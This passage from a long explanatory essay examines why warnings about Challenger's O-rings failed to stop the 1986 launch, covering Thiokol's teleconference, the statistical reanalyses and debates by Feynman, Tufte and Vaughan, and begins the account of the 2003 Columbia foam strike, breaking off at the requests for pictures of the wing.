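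Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, showed why no engineer could have met this standard. He asked Boisjoly whether he had been trying to prove that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the six seals of this kind on Challenger's boosters had held.

Suppose each of the six joints had an independent one-in-six chance of failing. An engineer who predicted that a particular joint would fail would usually be wrong. But the chance that all six would hold is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, so NASA would lose the shuttle about two times in three.

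Mason defended the decision at the closed session by saying that every flight goes somewhat beyond what tests have demonstrated. He thought everyone would have accepted 50°F, so the only question was how much lower they could go. Sally Ride, an astronaut and physicist on the commission, answered that NASA was supposed to explore such limits in tests, not in flight. Mason was right that demanding complete proof of safety would have grounded every shuttle, but NASA could decide without proof of either safety or danger by weighing the added risk against the harm of delay. By the rule p > C/L, if a two-day delay was a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, NASA should have waited if the cold added more than a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Nobody on the call had evidence that the added risk was below that.

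Mulloy seems to have been thinking about later launches too. A permanent 53°F limit would have disrupted many winter launches, including those NASA planned from California. But the managers could have postponed this launch and argued about a permanent rule later. They treated the two decisions as one, as officials had with making and injecting the swine flu vaccine. Marshall's resident manager in Florida expected mornings in the fifties by Thursday, only two days after the planned launch. McDonald suggested waiting until the afternoon, when he expected 48°F to 50°F, but the NASA managers told him they had already ruled that out because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas. When Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, asked why Thiokol could not have waited a day, Mason said the company would have gained no more information, and Kutyna replied that it would have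 gained a higher temperature.

### Did the managers understand the warning?

Mulloy, Hardy and Lund could evaluate the O-ring warning in the sense that matters here, but they evaluated it wrongly. Mulloy and Hardy worked with the technical data, followed the argument about the rings and disputed it point by point. During Thiokol's private discussion, Hardy went over the charts with his own advisers, and by his account none of them disagreed with him. Lund, who changed his recommendation, was Thiokol's top engineer. A common account of Challenger, in which managers who did not understand the engineering overruled experts who did, therefore does not fit the teleconference well.

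Their reasons for discounting the cold were weaker than they thought, even given what people knew that night. The soot on the 75°F flight proved that something besides cold could cause a leak, but not that cold was harmless, and Thiokol had already acknowledged in its charts that temperature was not the only factor. Statisticians, the graphics expert Edward Tufte and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later disputed at length whether a better presentation of the flight record would have settled the matter.

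Mulloy also relied on two tests at 30°F in which O-rings had not leaked. When Ride asked him whether the ring had been in an actual joint, he said no. It had been in a fixture with a fixed gap, so the tests did not reproduce the widening that worried Boisjoly. Her question was a quick check that someone without the warner's expertise can carry out or order. Another would have been to ask for any test of the complete joint near the forecast temperature. Kilminster told the closed session that Thiokol had never tested it below 47°F. The engineers gave little weight even to the 47°F tests, because workers had packed the putty by hand in a way that was impossible on a real flight.

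The reliance on the secondary ring is harder to assess. In December 1982 NASA had reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and nobody should count on the backup. Mason answered that the reclassification reflected what happened after the joint bent, and that the secondary ring still gave protection in the first fraction of a second. McDonald agreed about this early protection, but it helped the crew only if the cold primary ring failed early. Boisjoly feared that the primary ring would hold or leak until after 170 milliseconds, by which time the secondary ring might have lost contact with the metal.

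Feynman also objected to the supposed threefold margin for erosion. At the public hearing he asked how one flight with a third of the tolerable erosion could show that another flight was unlikely to have three times as much. Mason called it a matter of judgment and admitted that the joint had not moved during the test with the cut rings. The managers most needed to know how long a ring at 29°F would take to seal, and none of their arguments established that.

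Experts at Thiokol may also have been less united than the common account implies. Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching, and Thompson believed that none of the roughly two dozen people who worked for him would have disagreed with him. But Lund guessed that five or six engineers were on each side. When Feynman asked for the four best seal experts, Lund first named Boisjoly and Thompson, who had both opposed the launch. According to Lund, the third expert had said he would have made the same decision as the managers. Lund did not know what the fourth thought. Lund and Mason had an interest in remembering a divided room, and they were partly inferring the views of people who had said little, but it is still uncertain how a vote would have gone.

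Someone who could not follow the argument about the rings could still have judged the warning by its source. Thiokol earned money by supplying motors for launches, so its advice to wait went against its own interest. Mulloy could not recall a similar last-minute disagreement over such a critical part of the booster. Because Thiokol so rarely objected, its false-alarm rate was probably low, which should have made the warning more persuasive. Hardy gave Thiokol's judgment some weight when he promised not to launch over its objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. Once Thiokol reversed itself, NASA's managers treated its new position as expert agreement with their own. By Goldman's reasoning, that agreement was weak evidence because Thiokol had changed its position after hearing theirs.

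People who knew the subject well also misunderstood each other. On a preliminary call at 5:45 p.m., Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into. Later McDonald said the cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, because the secondary was already in position. He meant this as a factor in choosing a safe temperature, but Hardy took it as support for launching, and Mason's group made the position of the secondary ring a main reason for reversing the recommendation. Neither Mason nor anyone else told NASA how divided Thiokol's engineers were after the private discussion.

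### What the launch officials never heard

NASA managed the shuttle in numbered levels. Mulloy and Reinartz were at Level III, which dealt with parts of the vehicle. Arnold Aldrich ran the whole shuttle program at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

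Before the main teleconference, Lovingood had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. He explained that the dispute concerned a Level III part and that his level had resolved it, with no written launch rule broken and no waiver needed. Kutyna told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

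Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They told him that rough seas were driving away the ships that recovered used boosters, and that NASA might lose parachutes and other equipment. McDonald, who overheard part of the call, remembered the equipment being valued at nearly $1 million. Reinartz and Mulloy also discussed ice on the launch pad with Aldrich, but not the O-rings. McDonald had been at the fax machine for part of the call and assumed they had already discussed the O-rings.

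Before the teleconference, Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol was worried about the cold. At about 5 a.m. they told him that the matter had been resolved, and he saw Kilminster's fax. He learned that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended waiting for 53°F, but not that its most outspoken seal experts still opposed the launch. The fax left out their opposition and included the unqualified assertion that "if the primary seal does not seat, the secondary seal will seat". Lucas was outside the formal launch chain and passed nothing on to Aldrich or Moore.

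Reports of the joint's earlier problems had also gone no higher than Marshall. In 1985 investigators found that gas had burned through the primary ring of a different joint, in a booster's nozzle, and damaged the secondary ring. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until engineers dealt with the problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings through the flight reviews, but the commission found no mention of the problem in the paperwork for Challenger's last flight. Aldrich said the booster project did not classify ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly log his office reviewed. The commission criticized Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

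Higher officials knew something about the joint. Managers at Levels I and II had signed off on the Criticality 1 classification in 1983, and McDonald had briefed people at headquarters about the seals in August 1985. But Aldrich and Moore did not know that the cold might make the known weakness much worse the next morning.

Thomas and Lucas said afterward that they would have objected to the launch, but by then everyone knew the result. Aldrich told the closed session that he would have reviewed the matter in detail but could not say what he would have decided. If Reinartz had called him after 11 p.m., Aldrich would have heard about a dispute that ended with both the manufacturer and Marshall in favor of launching. He might also have found the dispute very hard to judge. Joseph Sutter, a commission member who had led the design of the Boeing 747, said "I still don't understand it" after spending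 the morning listening to the participants explain whether the secondary ring worked.

### The warning about ice

Aldrich did hear a different contractor's warning that morning. Workers had left water running through the launch tower's pipes to keep them from freezing, and it had covered parts of the tower in ice. Rockwell International, which built the shuttle orbiter, feared that ice might hit the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles at liftoff. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, was watching from California. He told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered it unsafe to launch.

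The message was weaker by the time it reached the 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, said that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Another vice president told Aldrich that the company did not have enough data to predict where all the ice would go. Aldrich took them to be describing a small added risk that they could not quantify, and he noted that Glaysher did not ask him to stop the launch. A senior NASA engineer said that it did not sound like the way Rockwell usually opposed a launch. Rockwell's vice president of engineering had separately told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen.

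NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter even if the wind rose from 10 knots to 15. Aldrich asked several of them, and all recommended going ahead. The commission agreed that Rockwell's recommendation had been ambiguous, but it still called the launch decision "questionable", because NASA again seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that flying was unsafe. It found that the ice did not cause the accident.

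Rockwell and Thiokol both warned that conditions were outside their experience and that they could not calculate the risk. A listener who judged only by the form of the warnings would have had trouble telling them apart. But Thiokol had, at least at first, stated a temperature and made an explicit recommendation, and it could point to physical evidence from an earlier flight. Aldrich's handling of the ice is a reason to doubt the commission's confidence that he would have delayed the launch for the O-rings. He heard an unquantified concern from a major contractor, consulted his engineers and went ahead.

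### Where the warning failed

The failure was different at different levels of the two organizations.

| Who | What they knew | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, Lund and the other Thiokol managers | The whole technical case and the continuing opposition of Boisjoly and Thompson | Judgment, possibly influenced by the wish to please NASA |
| Mulloy and Hardy | The technical case, but not how Thiokol's engineers were divided | Mainly judgment |
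| Reinartz | The same, and Lovingood's advice to alert Aldrich | Judgment, which then prevented transmission |
| Lucas | That Thiokol had raised a concern and then recommended launch | Transmission, in part |
| Aldrich, Moore and Thomas | Nothing about the dispute over the rings | Transmission |
| Aldrich, on the ice | That Rockwell could not assure safety | Possibly understanding, though the warning was ambiguous and the ice did no known harm |

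The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". McDonald said that he had felt pressure from Mulloy's and Hardy's remarks, and Boisjoly believed that his managers had felt it too. Mason denied that the remarks had much effect on him. He and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts that convinced them the rings had enough margin. The timing supports the commission's conclusion, because the managers changed their recommendation soon after Marshall attacked it, without any new measurement of how fast a cold ring would seal. But Mason and Lund could have sincerely believed their reasons even if they found them convincing partly because NASA wanted to launch.

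## 1986 to 2002: the dispute over why the Challenger warning failed

Most people now agree that the managers at Thiokol and Marshall misjudged the O-ring warning, but they disagree about why. Between 1986 and 2002, investigators and scholars variously blamed a missing analysis, management's exaggerated faith in the shuttle, the engineers' charts and a habit of accepting damage.

### The flights without damage

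The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains two graphs that plot damage to the O-rings in the joints between booster segments against temperature. Both count erosion, excessive heating and blow-by (hot gas getting past a ring) as damage. One graph includes only the seven flights with damage. Its points form a rough U, with the most damage at 53°F, a little in the sixties and more at 75°F, so cold does not look especially dangerous. The other graph adds the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

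In the commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. One of the 20 should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. That leaves 23 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven with damage is

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004, or about one in 250.

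A change in the leak test does not explain away the link between cold and joint damage. In early 1984 technicians raised the test's standard pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, which could blow holes in the putty. The Rogers Commission's table of flights shows damage to the segment joints on one of the first nine flights and six of the next 15. All four cold flights were among those 15, so the higher pressure could have produced the same pattern. But within that group, every cold flight had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did, which would happen by chance about one time in 91.

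The commission went too far when it concluded that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. Four cold flights are too few to establish that, because all four would have damage one time in 16 even if the true rate were 50%.

### From damage to disaster

In 1989, three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, used the record of those 23 flights to estimate the danger of launching at 31°F, which they took as the forecast temperature for launch time. In their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's University of Waterloo course handout *Challenger*, they argue that proof that it was unsafe to launch could only have been a probability, because the damage was partly random.

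Their method, logistic regression, estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If p is the chance that a particular primary ring suffers damage and T is the joint temperature, the model is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × T.

The model is log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT, where p is the probability that a primary field-joint O-ring is damaged at temperature T. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The simplest version treats the six rings on each flight, three in each booster, as independent. A computer then finds the a and b that make the observed damage most probable. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so every 10-degree drop in temperature multiplies the odds of damage by about 3.2.

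| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to a given ring | Chance of damage to at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 15% |
| 60°F | 14% | 58% |
| 53°F | 26% | 84% |
| 31°F | 82% | Nearly 100% |

Damage is not disaster, and all seven flights with damaged rings landed safely. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) shows how to get from one to the other by multiplying the chances of successive failures in a joint at 31°F:

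1. Gas erodes the primary ring. A logistic regression puts this at 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1.
2. Gas also blows past the eroded ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases, or 0.29.
3. Gas then erodes the secondary ring. This had happened in 2 of 7 cases, or 0.29.
4. The eroded secondary ring fails. This had never happened, so the flight record gives no estimate. Call the chance s.

The first three numbers multiply to about 0.079. With six joints, the chance that at least one fails completely is 1 − (1 − 0.079 × s)⁶. That is 11% if s is a quarter and 39% if s is 1, meaning the secondary ring is certain to fail. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 1% to 12% when s is a quarter.

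Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F and about a 2% chance at 60°F, so waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. By the rule that compares the harm of a delay with the expected harm it prevents, NASA should have waited unless the delay was more than 11% as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Even if the statisticians had exaggerated the reduction in risk a hundredfold, NASA should still have waited if the delay was less than about a thousandth as bad as the disaster.

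The 2% risk in mild weather is alarming too. At that risk per flight, NASA would have had about a 62% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so the clean record was no reason to rule out a 2% risk. A manager who believed the analysis would have had grounds to stop flying in mild weather as well.

### Extrapolating to 31°F

The coldest flight in the data was at 53°F, so the statisticians had to extend their curve 22 degrees lower, to 31°F. Michael Lavine objected to this in an exchange with two of them, *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991). Below 53°F, the curve's shape comes from the chosen formula, and formulas that fit the flights about equally well can give quite different answers at 31°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation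 "enormous". They consider logistic regression inherently deficient for this purpose and would have experts judge how strong the effect of temperature is.

Other statisticians have tested how much the estimated risk depends on the formula. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) revisits David Draper's analysis, which used models with different formulas and explanatory variables. Disagreement among the models made up 28.5% of the total uncertainty, and the interval for the chance of O-ring failure at 31°F ran from 33% to 100%. KIPAC's tutorial *O-ring Failure Rates Prior to the Challenger Shuttle Loss* uses a curve that can level off in the cold or show no trend. It gives an 83% chance of some damage at 36°F, with a 68% interval from 58% to 96%. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, added expert opinion to the flight data, which lowered the estimate for 31°F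 from about 99% to 87%.

These are all estimates of damage based on the same 23 flights, so Lavine's objection to the 13% as a measurement holds. But it does little to support launching. Rubber does not seal faster as it hardens, so the danger at 31°F was presumably at least as great as at 53°F, where the engineers had seen their worst blow-by in a segment joint. They did not know how much greater it might be, which was a reason to wait.

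A more serious problem for the missing-analysis explanation is that the managers had already conceded part of what the graph would have shown. In his fax, Kilminster accepted that the cold might let more gas past the primary ring and relied on the secondary ring to hold. The flight record could have undermined the claim that the temperature data were "not conclusive", but it could not have shown s, the chance that the secondary ring would fail.

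### Feynman and the one-in-100,000 shuttle

Feynman thought NASA's managers were badly wrong about the shuttle's overall reliability. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

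Feynman compared the estimates with the history of solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might get the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle's two boosters doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a manned flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

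Twenty-four safe flights could not settle the question, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had a 79% chance of such a record. Feynman thought the eroded O-rings were better evidence, because the designers had not expected any erosion. Managers claimed a threefold safety margin. Feynman compared this to claiming the same margin for a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, even though the crack shows that the design has already failed.

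Two managers who understand O-rings equally well can reasonably respond differently to the same warning if they start with different estimates of the risk. Suppose engineers object before 90% of the launches that would end in disaster and before 1% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a manager who initially puts the risk of disaster at 1 in 100 should raise it to about 48% after an objection. A manager who starts at 1 in 100,000 should raise it to about 1 in 1,100, and could reasonably launch if a delay was a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle.

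It is harder to say whether this happened on January 27. Mulloy and Hardy argued about rings and test results, not overall failure rates. Feynman did not know whether managers believed their figure or used it to reassure the government and protect their funding. The engineers also disagreed. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's estimated 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A manager who asked for an estimate would have had to choose among answers that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Still, Feynman was right about the size of the risk. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, even though it redesigned the booster joint after the first loss.

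Feynman found one group that he thought judged its own work honestly, the shuttle's programmers. After they had tested their software, a separate team tested it again, as a customer looking for faults would. Unlike the booster managers, who accepted erosion on real flights, the programmers treated any error found at that stage as very serious, even though nobody was in danger, and studied how it had arisen.

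### Would one graph have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts. He counted 13 and found that none properly linked temperature to damage. The charts gave temperatures for only two earlier flights, in January and October 1985, leaving out 92% of the temperature data. He also thought the engineers were wrong to emphasize blow-by. The October flight, at 75°F, had blow-by, so it looked like a counterexample to the link between cold and damage, but it had no erosion in the segment joints.

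Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown, which plotted every flight by temperature and a damage score. The January 1985 flight scored 11 and the October 1985 flight scored 4. With such a graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Dixon makes much the same argument in *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, a lesson for economics students, and states that the decision-makers had all the necessary data.

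Boisjoly co-wrote a reply to Tufte (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) that makes three main objections. He had his own conduct to defend, but he also knew better than Tufte what information he had at the time.

The engineers did not have the temperatures for most past flights. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only the two 1985 flights in their charts and some test firings on the ground. In September 1985 Boisjoly asked for the air temperatures at past launches, along with other data, and received none of it. He did not invent this account in response to Tufte, because he told Wujek, an engineer at Berkeley, in November 1993, before Tufte's criticism, that the data were not available before the accident. Dixon's contrary statement carries less weight because he shows only that the numbers existed by the time the commission published them.

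A graph using only air temperatures would also have been less convincing. The January 1985 flight, which worried Boisjoly most, launched in 64°F air after days of unusual cold, with its O-rings still at about 53°F. Plotting it by air temperature would have moved it 11 degrees closer to the warmer flights.

**The engineers feared blow-by more than erosion.** A ring that seals can survive some erosion, but if it never seals, hot gas flows around it and removes the rubber much faster. The October soot was light gray and covered only 30 to 40 degrees of the joint's circumference, much less than the black soot from January. Robison and colleagues therefore saw the two flights as evidence that blow-by got worse in the cold, rather than treating the October flight as a counterexample.

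This is a good account of the physics, but it leaves the engineers with very little data, because only those two flights in the commission's table had blow-by in a segment joint. The National Academies found no statistically significant effect of temperature on whether an eroded ring also leaked. They did find that blow-by in these joints was much more common with erosion (29%) than without it (1.5%). Tufte was therefore justified in treating erosion as relevant to the danger, even if he misunderstood why the engineers focused on soot.

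Robison and colleagues are probably wrong to say that Tufte mixed two kinds of temperature, using ring temperatures for the two 1985 flights and air temperatures for all the others. Tufte labeled his axis as the temperature of the joints, and the Rogers Commission had published a joint temperature for every flight, including 53°F and 75°F for those two.

The reply shows that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph that evening, which refutes his charge that they were incompetent. Tufte was also too confident about the effect the graph would have had. He knew which of many possible causes to put on the horizontal axis, whereas the engineers also suspected the putty and the leak tests. Managers who expected the secondary ring to hold could have seen the graph and still recommended launch. Still, a complete graph would probably have strengthened Boisjoly's case by giving him some of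 the numbers he lacked that night.

Robison and colleagues also explain why the engineers chose 53°F, a limit that looked arbitrary to Mulloy. By their account, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the cause of the blow-by. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, so the engineers felt unable to make that argument again. They argued instead for staying within the temperature range of past flights. NASA's managers were therefore criticizing a fallback argument, whose weaknesses did not apply to the engineers' underlying concern.

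### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected that managers had knowingly broken rules. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she reviewed 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews conducted for the commission, and did her own interviews. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that she examined the three most controversial apparent violations and found that each had followed NASA's rules. Her explanation was the "normalization of deviance", her term for the gradual acceptance of an anomaly because earlier occurrences did no harm.

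The history of the joint fits this description well:

- November 1981: On the shuttle's second flight, gas erodes a primary ring by 0.053 inches. The design allowed for no erosion at all. Thiokol blames holes in the putty.
- February and March 1984: Erosion appears again. Thiokol calculates that gas can remove at most 0.090 inches and reports that a ring missing 0.095 inches still seals in a test. NASA headquarters approves the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
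- April 1985: Gas erodes a ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Investigators decide that the ring had never sealed, perhaps because of a hair or a piece of lint, and the flights continue.

Each decision had a technical argument behind it, and both engineers and managers accepted many of these arguments. Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She added two other causes: schedule and budget pressure, which made compromises on safety seem ordinary, and the loss of detail as information moved up the hierarchy. That loss of detail is consistent with the gaps in what Aldrich and Moore knew on the morning of the launch.

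Her account also helps explain how NASA received Thiokol's warning. The company faxed NASA much the same data it had used to justify earlier launches. Thiokol had told Marshall's managers for years that this damage was acceptable, before citing it one evening as a reason not to launch.

Considerable evidence suggests that not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported in October 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1978 and 1979 he wrote memos, signed by his branch chief, that warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to them. In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale motor firings at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, and NASA answered that existing and planned tests were enough. Before the first shuttle flew, people with authority had heard that the joint was dangerous and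 had overruled the objection. That looks less like a slow drift than Vaughan's phrase implies.

Feynman and Vaughan also disagree about how to describe the managers. He compared their reliance on past flights to Russian roulette. She replied that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis had convinced them that flying was safe. Both can be right, since a person can sincerely believe a bad analysis. Feynman objected to the officials' confidence in their formula for erosion, which came from fitting a curve to scattered data. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

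The theory is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. An investigator who knows which part failed can trace how people accepted its defects for years. Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, where turbine blades had cracked and officials had redefined failure to mean a blade that broke completely, but those engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight. Nobody has counted the anomalies NASA accepted that never hurt anyone, so it is impossible to say how strongly normalization predicts an accident. The theory also cannot explain why Boisjoly and Thompson, who had worked within the same culture, objected so strongly the night before the launch.

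### What the decision-makers should have done differently

The explanations imply different remedies, and not all of them were available on the night of the teleconference.

| Explanation | What the decision-makers should have done | Could they have done it that night? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing analysis | Compare damage with temperature across all flights | Only roughly, without calculated ring temperatures |
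| Overconfidence in the shuttle | Start from the failure rate of similar rockets | Yes, because a rough figure was enough |
| Poor charts | Ask for one chart showing temperature and damage together | Only for two flights |
| Normalization of deviance | Treat unexpected damage as a failure until someone could explain it | No, this had to begin years earlier |

Feynman's explanation is strongest as an account of what a sensible manager should have believed, but nobody has shown that the official odds influenced the teleconference. Vaughan gives the most convincing account of why the managers found the damage reassuring, provided it allows for the people who were never reassured. The commission was right that the flight record contained useful evidence of a temperature effect. Boisjoly's reply refutes Tufte's stronger claim that the engineers had this evidence and failed to show it.

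That reply also moves some responsibility for the missing analysis from the engineers to the people who could have supplied the data. Boisjoly asked for launch temperatures four months before the accident. A manager could have made sure he got them without following the argument about O-rings or judging whether he was right.

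## January 2003: the foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, for a 16-day science mission. About 82 seconds into the flight, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers canceled the request. On February 1, as Columbia reentered the atmosphere, superheated air entered a hole in the wing and melted the aluminum inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

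Thiokol's engineers had told NASA not to launch Challenger, but nobody told Columbia's managers that the shuttle was going to be lost. Columbia's engineers said that the damage might be anything from acceptable to "horrible" and that they needed to look at it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many of the emails, logs and meeting transcripts from the flight, so readers can follow almost hour by hour how the managers decided not to look at the damage.

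### Foam, tile and carbon

The tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at hundreds of degrees below zero, and its foam kept ice from building up on the outside. The loose piece came from the left bipod ramp, a mound of foam shaped by hand where the tank joined the shuttle. Air resistance slowed the piece from about 1,568 to 1,022 miles per hour in less than a fifth of a second. The shuttle did not slow down, so its wing hit the foam at roughly 545 miles per hour. The foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, and at that speed it carried more than 16,000 foot-pounds of energy. The designers had required the heat shield to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds, because they had also required the tank not to shed dangerous debris.

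The shuttle's external tank shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Shuttles kept landing safely with dented tiles, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. This was a clear case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In October 2002 foam hit a booster, and it came from the same ramp as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers asked for an explanation but let two more missions fly before it was due, and Columbia's was the second. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight, had attended the review that accepted the decision to keep flying. On January 21 she reread the argument for it and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is".

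Before Columbia's launch, NASA knew of four flights that had lost foam from this ramp. All four had ended safely, but that would happen about 41% of the time even if each such loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle.

Two materials protected the parts of the wing that the foam might have hit. Tiles covered the underside, and they insulated well but were so soft in places that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA's *Orbiter Thermal Protection System* puts the number of tiles on Columbia's early flights at more than 32,000. Black tiles could withstand up to 2,300°F, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, but the front edges of the wings got hotter than that. NASA protected each front edge with 22 curved panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard, brittle composite.

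The tiles and the RCC panels also failed differently. A gouge in a tile left thinner insulation over the aluminum skin, and the skin might or might not burn through. A large hole in an RCC panel let hot gas straight into the wing.

### An equation outside its range

A group of engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. For the tiles, they used an equation called Crater. Engineers had developed its ancestor in 1966 to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids, and NASA normally used Crater on launch day to assess small pieces of ice. It gives the depth p to which a projectile penetrates a tile:

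p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6)).

L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, and ρₚ is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from fitting the equation to tests.

Those tests set the equation's validated range, which the Board listed beside the values for Columbia.

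| | Range for Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the tested range, but its volume was far outside it. The Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. The team's highest estimate during the flight was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times.

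If two projectiles have the same density and the same speeds V and V*, and hit the same kind of tile, their predicted depths differ only by the factor L^0.45 × d^0.55, where L is length and d is diameter. This factor is 0.96 for a test cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 inch across, and 10.3 for a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across, the size the team used. Crater therefore predicts that the larger piece will go about 11 times as deep. The larger piece has about 1,700 times the volume of the test cylinder, and no test had shown whether the relationship still held at that size.

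Over the holiday weekend of January 18, a Boeing engineer in Houston estimated the tile damage with Crater, which he had used only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California, whose work Boeing had just transferred to Houston. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminum skin to the heat of re-entry.

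The team discounted this result for two reasons. First, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in tests, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". This was a mistake, because the tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the team could not tell from them whether Crater would overpredict or underpredict the damage from a piece of 1,200 cubic inches. Second, the equation ignored a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. This reason was physically sensible, although nobody had tested whether the layer would stop a piece that large.

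For the RCC panels, the team used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with ice. It predicted that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would go through. The team worked out 15 possible strikes from the foam's likely path. Twelve hit tile and only one hit RCC, at 21 degrees, so the formula predicted a hole in that case. The engineers reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, exactly the angle of the one RCC strike. Some members of the team were uncomfortable with the judgment, but nobody analyzed the RCC further.

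### Three requests for pictures

All of these estimates depended on where the foam had hit, and the launch cameras had not recorded a clear view. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing. The astronauts could not see the inner panels of the front edge from inside Columbia. But the US military had telescopes and other sensors that could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and three requests for their help set out through NASA by different routes:

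- January 17: The head of the group that reviews launch film asks Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager in Florida, for pictures of the left wing.
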